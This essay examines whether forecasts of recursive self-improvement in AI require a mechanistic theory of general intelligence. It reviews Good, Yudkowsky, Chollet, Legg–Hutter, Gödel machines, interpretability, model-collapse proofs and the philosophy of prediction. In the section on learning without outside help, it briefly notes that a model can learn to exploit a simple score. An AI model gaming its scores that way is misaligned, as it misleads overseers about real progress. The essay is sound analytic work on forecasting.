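# Whether forecasts of recursive self-improvement require a theory of general intelligence

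## What the forecasts claim and why a theory is demanded of them

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next ones. Since the 1960s, some researchers have forecast that this process will make machine capabilities rise very fast. Critics say these forecasts are guesswork because nobody understands intelligence well enough to say how it would grow. The process has already begun in a modest way, and the dispute is about where it will lead. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites a claim by the AI company Anthropic that its language model Claude has written 80% of the code the company merges into its shared codebase.

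I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

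Most of this follows from the definition, since a machine that outdoes people at everything outdoes them at machine design. The definition does not determine how big each improvement would be or how much harder the next one would become. Good commented on size only once, saying he thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation for that figure.

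Good had mixed views on whether a theory was needed. He thought that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would take a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both, and he proposed a theory of how groups of neurons hold memory and meaning. But he also expected an artificial neural network to handle much of meaning by itself if its designers chose the parameters well. He forecast an intelligence explosion but declined to guess what principles later machines would use to design their successors.

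The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is newer than Good's argument. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing the phrase, and plausibly with coining it. Yudkowsky extended Good's argument in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) and later writings. In his version, the process starts from a "seed AI", which Salvaggio describes as the catalyst for explosive growth. Yudkowsky expected a break with the past because an AI could rewrite the part of itself that thinks, which people have never done in millennia of improving their tools and knowledge.

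In the forum discussion *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, one participant separates an "easy" form, in which AI researchers take over from human ones and build other, better systems, from a "hard" form, in which a system changes its own design and keeps its memories and goals. If GPT-5 trained GPT-6 from scratch, that would be the easy form. Everything below needs only the easy form, to which the word "self" applies rather loosely, because the improvement occurs across a line of systems instead of in a single mind that rewrites itself.

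### Five claims that a forecaster may make

Someone who forecasts recursive self-improvement may mean that it is possible, that it will happen, that it will happen by a certain date, that it will proceed at a certain speed, or that it will raise capabilities to a certain level. People switch between these claims, which need very different support.

The claim that a machine could do AI research requires the least theory, and even a fierce critic of the field can accept it. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computation, argues in "Creative Blocks", an essay the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in abridged form, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be possible. By AGI he means a machine with every cognitive ability characteristic of people. His reason is that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything that the laws of physics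 require physical objects to do. This implies that some program can do AI research, since people can.

Anyone who forecasts that recursive self-improvement will happen is also predicting that somebody will pay for it and that nobody will stop it. A theory of intelligence would be little help in predicting either. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition defeated in the first three months of 2026, and they think political barriers could stop an acceleration that was technically achievable.

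Predicted dates for advanced AI have a poor record. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, takes a generation to be about 30 years and calls him clearly overoptimistic. Forecasters still name dates. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Salvaggio, predicted that AI systems as good as the best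 human AI researchers were only a couple of months away.

Speed is a separate matter from the date. In a study that the AI evaluation organisation METR published in August 2025, participants estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute (roughly, computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms that use it) would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records.

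How far the process goes is a separate question from how fast it goes. AI systems might triple the pace of research for a year and then run out of improvements to find. Good's phrase about leaving human intelligence "far behind" is a claim about extent, as is Patel's further forecast that AI will at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

### Acceleration, explosion and the scores behind them

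These claims are hard to tell apart because writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Some define it so broadly that almost any technology in human history would qualify, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this disagreement by defining four narrower terms.

| Term | What it means | What it leaves open |
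|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system puts out today becomes an input to it tomorrow | Whether the loop is strong enough to matter; most technologies arguably have one |
| Automatable research | AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether companies do replace their researchers, since adoption may be slow or regulation may intervene |
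| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities, without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute | How long the acceleration lasts |
| Intelligence explosion | Capabilities go to infinity in finite time | What happens in reality as the model nears that point |

Growth in capability can accelerate forever without being an explosion in the strict sense, which requires capability to become infinite in a finite time. Suppose capability doubles in one year, then in six months, then in three months, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. These periods add up to two years, so capability doubles infinitely many times by then. Now suppose the doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on. Growth still keeps getting faster, but the periods have no finite total, so capability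 remains finite at every date. If outside inputs stay flat, this slower series is a self-sustaining acceleration but not a strict explosion. Many authors use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for any very rapid rise in capabilities driven by self-improvement. The phrase has that looser sense below, except where an author means the strict one.

Good argued that if research can be automated, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues object to "unquestionably" because fully automated research can still slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if some necessary input runs short. Whether it would slow down depends on the size of these effects, so a forecaster needs some way of measuring them.

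One common measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number for each model. The research group Epoch AI estimates it from results on 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Any one benchmark tends to stop distinguishing the best models within one to three years, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale. It works out which tests are harder by comparing the results of models that took the same tests, and a model earns a higher score by doing better on the harder ones. Because the number means little alone, Epoch AI also fits a curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI value into an expected test result. GPT-5 mini at its medium setting, for instance, has an ECI of about 142, and it scored 78% on a mock competition exam in mathematics and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath problems. The procedure ranks models and tests by results but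 doesn't explain why a model succeeds.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method gets the same result from half the compute, efficiency doubles. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The training compute needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. They add that a fuller measure would also include performance on practical tasks and account for methods that help more at one scale of training than at another.

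### The demand for a theory

A mechanistic account of something is a theory that says which parts and processes produce it, so that one can work out what happens when they change. The theory requirement is the claim that a credible forecast of rapid recursive self-improvement needs such an account of general intelligence, which here means the capacity to perform well across many different tasks, including new ones, though rival definitions exist. Critics seldom set the argument out in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

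1. The forecast concerns the growth of general intelligence.
2. Only someone who knows the mechanism that produces a quantity can credibly forecast its growth. A weaker version, 2b, limits this to cases where the process behind past growth is about to change.
3. There is no accepted mechanistic account of general intelligence.

So the forecast is not credible.

With the strong form of premise 2, the conclusion follows without any further premise. With 2b, the critic has to add that recursive self-improvement would change the process behind past growth, because AI systems would be doing work that human researchers used to do. This addition is plausible, and the version of the argument that uses it is more serious because it allows ordinary forecasts from past trends and applies only to trends whose cause may soon disappear.

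Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, contains a milder version of the argument. The reviewer finds it embarrassing that we don't understand what we mean by "intelligence", and concludes that any predicted date for human-level AI is very uncertain, which is a reason only to widen the error bars on forecasts. The reviewer also reports, without objecting, that most experts expect human-level AI before the end of the century if current trends continue.

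Deutsch is much harsher, though his target is building AGI more than forecasting it. He thinks people are set apart by their ability to create new explanations through conjecture and criticism, an account of knowledge he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Without that account, he argues, one cannot even begin to guess what an AGI program would have to do. His essay in *Aeon Magazine* compares hoping to build an AGI without understanding in detail how it works to hoping that a skyscraper will take off once it has enough floors. If he is right, forecasts that ever larger systems will lead to AGI fail because this will not happen, whatever method the forecaster used. He argues separately that nobody can predict knowledge that has not yet been created. Still, he is not confident that AGI is far off, since he finds it plausible that a single idea stands in the way.

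One reviewer of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes closer to the argument in the form above. Yudkowsky and Soares call humanity's knowledge of how intelligence works dismal, yet treat the arrival of superintelligent AI as predictable. The reviewer complains that they never ask what AI systems do when they succeed at chess or at predicting protein structure, or whether scientific discovery is the same sort of task. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that people can grow machines smarter than themselves without understanding intelligence. The reviewer objects that AI systems only find and reproduce correlations in data, and that there is no evidence that innovation consists of that.

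It is fair to ask for an argument at that point. But "it finds correlations" is far from a mechanistic account, since we can't use it to work out which tasks are out of reach. And if the lack of a theory rules out confident forecasts of rapid growth, it also rules out equally confident forecasts that growth will stop.

Few people in this debate dispute premise 3. Yudkowsky and Soares grant it, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the science of AI capabilities as in its infancy, although they think it may be possible to measure how strongly capability feeds back into research without fully understanding it. Premise 1 is weaker than it looks. It fits Good's forecast, which is about a machine that surpasses people at everything, but Clark's is about a machine that can build an AI system, and such a machine might be mediocre at many other things. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise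 2.

### What "credible" means

In this report, a forecast is credible if the forecaster states how uncertain it is, it comes from a method with a track record, and some possible outcome would count against it. A credible forecast can still turn out wrong. The definition doesn't require a known mechanism, because that would make premise 2 true by definition and therefore uninteresting.

Good's forecast does better on these tests than one might expect, because he gave rough odds and a deadline, and the deadline has passed. But he had no method that had ever worked on a question of this kind. Minsky gave a looser deadline and, in the sentence Mitchell quotes, no odds.

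Clark's forecast has a number and a date. He gave a 40% chance that 2028 would end without a system that could build its own successor, so that outcome would count only moderately against him. It would favour, by nine to four, a sceptic who had given it a 90% chance. That is some evidence about whose judgement to trust, but it is far from conclusive. People may also disagree about whether a given system "could" have built its successor.

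The track record test is the hardest to meet. Superforecasters earned their records on other kinds of question. People who extrapolate trends in AI built theirs while human researchers did most of the work, and premise 2b is the claim that such a record no longer counts as evidence once AI systems take over that work.

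## What a theory of general intelligence would be, and what existing ones predict

A theory of general intelligence would help forecast recursive self-improvement if it could be used to work out two quantities: how much better an AI system becomes at AI research when its designers change its size, training or design by a given amount, and how much harder the next improvement is to find. No accepted mechanistic account does this (premise 3), but many partial and idealised theories exist, and this section examines how close they come to giving either quantity. How general intelligence is defined also matters for premise 1, that the forecasts are about general intelligence.

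Researchers use the term "theory of intelligence" for at least four things: measures of intelligence, mathematical descriptions of a perfect agent, explanations of what happens inside trained networks, and partial theories borrowed from fields such as psychology.

### Measures of intelligence

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well on one kind of test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general factor, g, to explain this. In modern sets of tests, g typically accounts for about 40 to 50% of the differences between people's scores. It is a statistical summary of how people differ, and it has no natural zero, so nobody can say that one person has twice as much g as another. A forecast that machine intelligence will double every year has no meaning on such a scale. g is also derived from people, whose brains are very similar, and AI systems'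 scores on different tests might not correlate in the same way. The same question arises for the ECI.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), tried to define intelligence for any agent at all. They imagine placing an agent, π, in every environment that a computer program could simulate. In each environment the agent acts, observes what happens and collects rewards. Its intelligence is then

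Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more, and each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. If an agent raises its reward by half a point in a single 10-bit environment, it gains as much as it would by going from total failure to perfection in 512 of the 20-bit ones.

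Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no procedure always finds the shortest program. Even an exact score wouldn't be enough for a forecast, since the formula applies to a finished agent and has no term for the compute, data or labour that went into building it. The score also can't exceed 1, because the weights add up to at most 1 and so does each reward. A strict intelligence explosion, in which capability goes to infinity, is therefore impossible by definition on this scale. But the formula doesn't rule out a machine going from below human level to far above it while its score rises only from 0.90 to 0.91.

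François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, the one that needed fewer games is more intelligent. On this definition, a company can make a system more skilled without making it more intelligent by paying for more practice. A system that learned to do AI research from an enormous number of worked research problems might score poorly on this measure and still be able to build its successor.

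*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) offers the most concrete measure. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score gives equal weight to ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and general knowledge, taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, psychologists' standard map of human cognitive abilities. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored just under 60%. At that rate, the score would reach 100% around the start of 2029. But that date comes from extending a line through two points, and the psychological model doesn't predict how fast scores will rise. Both systems also scored zero on storing new long-term memories, a possible obstacle that the total doesn't show.

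None of these definitions makes premise 1 true of narrower forecasts such as Clark's. Building a successor takes one set of related skills: writing code, designing experiments, and judging which results to trust. These skills may turn out to require general intelligence, but the critic would have to argue that they do.

### Perfect agents and self-rewriting machines

Hutter had described an agent that would get the highest possible score on this measure before he and Legg published it. The agent, AIXI, considers every program that could be generating what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No computer can run it. Hutter also described a limited version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. This version needs on the order of t × 2^l steps for every decision,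 and for programs of just 100 bits, 2^l is about 10^30.

AIXI is optimal from its first step, so it has no reason to improve itself. The theory sets an upper limit on what an agent can do but does not predict how fast a real system could approach it.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is closer to the subject because it rewrites itself. It starts with a formal description of its hardware, its code, its goal and the available information about its environment. While it works, part of it searches for a proof that a rewrite would serve the goal better than keeping the current code and continuing to search. When it finds one, it makes the rewrite, which may alter any part of the machine, including the proof searcher. Because the proof must account for rewrites the machine might otherwise have found later, Schmidhuber could show that each change is, in a strong sense, the best available.

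How fast a Gödel machine would improve depends on how long it takes to find the proofs, and the theory gives no estimate of that time. Some useful rewrites may have no proof at all. Even for an ordinary rewrite, such as a better training method for a neural network, nobody knows how to write down a proof that it will help, because its benefits depend on messy facts about data.

Engineers have therefore replaced proof with statistical tests and benchmark results, according to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026). The best-known example is the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), built by a team from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit software. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, has the agent change its own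 code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Versions that still work go into the archive, even if they aren't the best so far, because a mediocre version may lead to a good one later.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The team also ran a version in which the agent that wrote the changes never improved, and that version did worse. This comparison matters most here because it isolates the recursive part of the process and shows that better agents were better at making agents. However, the language model inside the agents stayed the same throughout, so the system improved only the tools and instructions around it. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the system also relied on benchmarks and criteria that people had designed.

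The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores without a theory of its own improvements, while the original Gödel machine, which has a complete one, has never run in full. This counts against the view that self-improvement must wait for a theory. But the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't provide a theory of how fast it will improve, so we know its rate of improvement only from observation.

Zhang and colleagues attempt a theory of when self-improvement can last. They start from John von Neumann's idea that machines below some level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build more complex ones, and the process can become "explosive". They suggest that the equivalent threshold for language models is introspection, which they define as a model's ability to simulate its own operations and the changes it might make to them. They think current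 models fall short of this threshold.

This would be useful to a forecaster who knew how far language models fall short of the threshold. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure of a language model's complexity is available, so they can't give that distance or a date for crossing the threshold. It is also unclear how much the threshold matters for the easy form of recursive self-improvement. A system that trains a separate successor needs to understand how to train models, but it may get by without a full description of itself, as human researchers do. Zhang and colleagues also prove that whether a change is an improvement is undecidable in general, which means that no single procedure gives the right answer for every possible change. The proof doesn't establish how often a procedure can be right about the changes that engineers or AI systems actually consider, and the results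 above show that testing can be right often enough to make progress.

### Explanations of trained networks

The demand for a mechanistic account, taken most literally, is for an explanation of how trained networks do what they do. Interpretability researchers try to provide this by studying the computations inside networks, and their clearest successes involve small ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a tiny network does addition on a clock face with 113 positions. The network turns each number into sines and cosines, combines them with standard trigonometric identities, and reads off the answer.

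For a long stretch of training, this network merely memorised its examples, and then its accuracy on new sums shot up. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could measure its parts, and they found that it had been forming gradually since well before the jump. Test scores alone would have given no warning. This is a reason to take the critic's demand seriously. If AI research ability depended on a mechanism that forms slowly and then suddenly improves performance, a forecaster who could measure the mechanism would see the acceleration coming, even if benchmarks gave no sign of it.

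Nobody can do this for AI research ability. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. It shows, for example, that when the model writes a rhyming couplet, it represents candidate rhymes before it starts the second line. But it also reports that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. Explaining one answer to one prompt also falls far short of explaining general ability, and it doesn't let anyone calculate what a model ten times as large could do.

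Learning theory instead asks what training must produce. One obstacle is that success at prediction doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. Zenil (2026) explains in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* that language models are trained mainly to match the probabilities of the next piece of text, and that many different internal procedures can match the same probabilities while disagreeing about cases outside the training data. In one of his experiments, an older statistical method predicted the next bit of a sequence substantially better than a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but it was no better at recovering the rule that generated the sequence or at extending it beyond the range of the examples.

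This limits what a forecaster can conclude from falling prediction error alone, which is what neural scaling laws describe. It also suggests that the critic is right to find current theory unsatisfying. Premise 3 still holds, because as of 2026 there are mechanistic accounts of particular behaviours but none of general intelligence.

### Borrowing from psychology

A forecaster who lacks the right theory can use a theory of something similar. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) says he would have liked a precise theory of how AI systems acquire cognitive abilities. He found that AI research didn't have one, so he turned to what psychologists know about human experts.

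According to this research, experts do well because they have built up accurate mental representations of their field through practice with good feedback. These representations help them notice what matters and predict what is likely to happen next. Weather forecasters and chess players become very good because they get quick, clear feedback, while clinical psychologists and stockbrokers mostly don't get it and improve less with experience. Experts also run small mental simulations, usually with about three causal factors and six steps.

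Sotala argues that machines could improve on people here, because a computer can simulate far more factors and follow several lines of thought at once. He cites a forecasting tournament in which, in the first year, superforecasters had an average error score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for other participants. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.5. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Since many superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on forecasting, he thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. He infers that modest increases in the size of a simulation could bring large gains.

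That inference is fragile, because superforecasters may differ from other people in ways that have nothing to do with the number of factors they consider. He also finds no nontrivial lower bound on how long an AI would need to reach superhuman ability, so he thinks that scenarios lasting days or weeks remain plausible. However, the lack of a lower bound means only that the theory doesn't rule out a fast transition, not that it provides evidence for one.

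Still, the psychology points to something a forecaster could measure without a theory of general intelligence. If skill depends on feedback, then how fast an AI system improves at AI research should depend on how long its experiments take. A system that can learn what it needs from tests that last minutes is like a chess player. If the important lessons come only from training runs that last months, it is more like a stockbroker, at least in how often it finds out whether it was right.

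### Chollet's case and Yudkowsky's reply

Several writers have used theory to argue against rapid self-improvement. Two years before he proposed his measure, Chollet wrote an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it almost paragraph by paragraph in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

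Chollet begins with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method of solving problems does better than random guessing when you average over all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist and that all intelligence is specialized for particular problems, such as those of living as an octopus or as a human.

Yudkowsky replies that most of the worlds in an average over all possible problems are pure noise, and we don't live in one of those. He illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of heads as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), or 5/6 after four heads in a row. A rule that always predicts 73% does slightly better if the coin's bias happens to be 73%, but Laplace's rule adapts to any bias. A person is even more general, because she would notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails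 and could then predict each toss, while Laplace's rule would converge on a one-third chance of heads every time. None of these methods beats guessing on a fair coin, but in a world that contains patterns, some work in many more situations than others, which is all that "general" needs to mean.

Yudkowsky is clearly right that generality comes in degrees. Chollet's own later measure, which compares how efficiently systems learn across a range of tasks, also depends on this.

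Chollet's central argument in the essay is that a mind is only one part of a system that includes a body, an upbringing and a culture, and that most human intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, tools and institutions. Improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, draw a similar distinction between intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology. If techne built the modern world, a very intelligent machine would not automatically be very powerful.

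In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but argues that it doesn't follow that it needs so much that everything slows down. His favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Starting from scratch, it surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge of the game in three days. He also asks why Chollet's argument doesn't rule out humans. Chimpanzees depend on their situation too, yet humans, a related species, went to the Moon.

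These examples refute the claim that dependence on a situation always makes progress slow, but they don't establish that AI research is like Go. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the winner of each is clear immediately, whereas an AI researcher has to run an experiment and may misread the result. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that minds can differ greatly in ability, but the gap between the species opened over millions of years of evolution, so we can't infer from it how long a machine would take.

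Chollet also appeals to the history of science, which already improves itself because better tools help scientists make better tools. He thinks its progress has been roughly linear because something always becomes a bottleneck. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks, though he broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science and blames bureaucracy. He also guesses that AI research would go perhaps 50 times faster if researchers could think 1,000 times faster, but at most 5 times faster if the same researchers had processors 1,000 times faster.

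These guesses are more useful than the rest of the exchange because evidence can correct them. They amount to claims about elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. If the elasticity is the same over the whole range, his figures imply about 0.57 for researchers' thinking speed and at most 0.23 for processor speed. He derives neither figure from a theory of intelligence, and nothing in Chollet's essay would yield different ones. Here they disagree about how research works.

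### Limits on learning without outside help

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes the more technical objection that a mind can't learn much by working on itself. He treats intelligence as the ability to predict. His ideal predictor starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees any evidence, and updates them by Bayes' rule as data come in. It could improve in only four ways. It could calculate more accurately, until its calculations were perfect, or faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could change its prior, but Benthall argues that it has no intelligent way to do so without data. Or it could get better data, which requires interacting with the outside world. He concludes that self-modification alone is unlikely to produce an intelligence explosion.

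The limits on accuracy and speed are real, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far existing systems are from them, and a system far below a limit can improve very quickly before reaching it. His point about priors is weaker than it looks, because engineers in effect change a network's prior when they change its design between generations, and they choose between designs by testing them on data. AI systems that build successors can do the same. Benthall says his argument isn't decisive. Its strongest part is the claim that hardware and data determine how fast AI improves, and finding out how severe that constraint is will require studying chips and experiments.

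Zenil goes further and offers a proof about a series of language models, each trained partly on fresh real-world data and partly on text from the previous model. The share of fresh data is α. If α stays above zero and the models can represent any data distribution perfectly, the series converges on the true distribution. Convergence fails when α falls to zero, which is what Zenil takes autonomous self-improvement to mean.

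Zenil identifies two ways for the series to go wrong. The first is a loss of variety. Suppose that one text in every 1,000 uses some rare but correct idea, and that each model learns only from 500 texts by its predecessor. The chance that none of the 500 contains the idea is 0.999^500, or about 61%. If that happens, the idea is lost, and no later model can recover it from the output of earlier ones. He shows that when α is zero, variety is expected to shrink in each generation until little is left.

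The second is drift. Zenil tracks the average of a model's output, μ, with the equation

μ(t+1) = (1 − α) μ(t) + α μ(P) + ξ

where μ(P) is the true average and ξ is a random error that each round of training adds. The fresh data pull the average back towards the truth. As α approaches zero the pull disappears, the errors pile up, and the average wanders off at random.

The equation also shows that any fixed share of fresh data above zero limits the drift. If α is constant and ξ has variance s², the variance of the drift settles at s²/(2α − α²), which is about 5 times s² when a tenth of the data is fresh and about 50 times s² when a hundredth is.

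Drift can also stay bounded when the share of fresh examples, α, falls towards zero. Suppose that every generation gets the same number of fresh examples, F, while the number of machine-made ones keeps growing. Each model then learns from a larger sample, so the sampling error shrinks as α falls. If sampling is the only source of error and a single example has variance σ², then s² is σ²/n and α is F/n, where n is the total number of examples. The smaller error offsets the smaller share, and if the variance of the drift starts below σ²/F, it stays there. The average is therefore never less reliable than an estimate from one generation's fresh data alone. Training can add other errors that don't shrink, and a series that avoids drift won't necessarily improve. Still, Zenil's conclusion about drift depends on errors staying the same size while the outside data shrink to nothing.

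Real training methods need not meet these conditions. Developers who want to automate AI research are trying to remove human labour, but they have no reason to cut off information from outside the model. They can keep the original human text and filter machine-made text before training on it. If a model writes 100 programs and a computer runs them all, the set that passes its tests carries information that the full set didn't. Zenil says his impossibility results don't apply to cases like this, where a formal, executable environment supplies the truth, as the rules of a game do or a compiler does when it checks code.

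He replies that most of what we care about has no perfect checker. A learned judge can degrade along with the model it judges, and a model can learn to exploit a simple score. This worry is serious, and there is some evidence that outside feedback matters. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which language models that revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds, and others in which models without outside feedback sometimes made their answers worse. AI research can be checked reliably in some respects but not others. Researchers can test whether a program runs and how well a model predicts text it has never seen, and the model can't simply make up the results. It is much harder to check whether a new model reasons better in general, and benchmark scores are an imperfect guide.

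So the theorem rules out recursive self-improvement in which models learn only from their own unfiltered output. It doesn't rule out a loop that also uses a good outside signal, or limit how fast such a loop could improve the models. That would depend on how quickly the signal arrives and how accurate it is.

### Confident denials need a theory too

Both people who expect self-improvement to be fast and people who expect it to be slow have been overconfident. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes an attendee of a workshop on the subject who was struck by how sure people were. Some were confident that the process would be so fast that a single winner would take everything, and others that it would be slow enough for several superintelligent agents to emerge. They can't all have had a theory that justified their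 confidence, and probably none of them did.

The reasoning behind the theory requirement applies just as much to forecasts of slow growth. Someone who gives rapid self-improvement a 1% chance is as confident as someone who gives it 99%, and strong premise 2 applies to forecasts in either direction. Theory can support some narrow denials, such as the one about models that train only on their own unfiltered output, but these don't establish the general claim that AI systems won't speed up AI research very much.

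The prediction that things will go on roughly as before is also a forecast, and it rests on a past trend. A critic may treat it as the default, on the grounds that the burden of proof lies with people who predict something dramatic. But under premise 2b, a trend stops being good evidence once the process behind it changes, and the critic's objection is that AI systems taking over research would be such a change. A critic who rejects the trend as evidence for fast progress therefore can't use it to argue for slow progress, but can consistently make no forecast and keep a wide range of outcomes open.

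A better argument for the sceptic is that predictions of imminent, transformative AI, including Good's and Minsky's, have a poor record, which is a reason to give the next one a low probability. This reasoning is sensible and uses no theory of intelligence. But a sceptic who relies on it accepts that a forecast about recursive self-improvement can be credible without a mechanistic account, and so can no longer hold the strong form of premise 2.

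## Whether prediction needs explanation

The strong form of premise 2 is that only someone who knows the mechanism behind a quantity can credibly forecast its growth. A closely related claim was the standard view among philosophers of science in the 1950s, but most had given it up by the late 1960s.

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws together with facts about the situation. Their first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water, where the mercury drops briefly and then rises quickly. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when warmed, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat slowly. The glass warms first and expands, which makes more room inside the tube, so the mercury level falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands and rises.

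Anyone who knew all this beforehand could have predicted the drop by the same deduction. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and that the only difference is whether we already know the event has happened. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. It sets a high standard for explanations. By that standard, saying that a car turned over because a tyre burst at high speed is not yet an adequate explanation, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

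The symmetry thesis makes two claims: that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every scientific prediction could later serve as an explanation. The critic of AI forecasts needs only the second, but even that does not show that forecasts require a theory of intelligence, because Hempel and Oppenheim ask for laws, not mechanisms. Galileo's law of falling bodies explains, in their sense, why a dropped ball lands when it does. Newton's laws explain why Galileo's law holds, but people could predict the ball's fall without that further explanation. In the same way, a reliable law linking research effort to AI progress would satisfy the symmetry thesis without any theory of intelligence.

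### Barometers, extinct species and noisy data

A good prediction doesn't have to explain what it predicts. When a barometer falls, rain is likely, but the barometer doesn't cause the rain, and Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* calls it a lousy explanation of the weather. Someone who forecasts from a barometer and counts how often rain follows can still state her uncertainty, build a track record and turn out to be wrong, so her forecasts are credible in the sense that matters here.

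In 1959 Michael Scriven attacked the other half of the thesis by arguing that evolutionary theory explains without predicting. After a species dies out, a biologist may be able to explain why, for example by showing that the climate dried and its food plants disappeared. She couldn't have predicted the extinction from the theory of natural selection, because an animal's fitness depends on its environment and the theory doesn't say how the environment will change. Douglas replies that evolutionary theory makes many predictions, including that rocks of a given age will contain certain kinds of fossil and that no human fossil will be found beside a *Tyrannosaurus*. She is right, but these aren't forecasts of which species will survive, so they don't refute Scriven's narrower point.

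Scriven's example doesn't bear directly on premise 2, which concerns predictions without explanations. But AI progress also depends on its environment, and a forecaster with a complete theory of intelligence would still have to predict chip supply, investor sentiment and the law.

Statisticians routinely distinguish explanation from prediction. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2011) criticises researchers in many disciplines for assuming that a model that explains well must also predict well. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a textbook on analysing insurance data, adopts her distinction. It lists economics and psychology as fields where people mostly analyse data to explain, while in others, such as natural language processing, the field that language models come from, they mostly want to predict.

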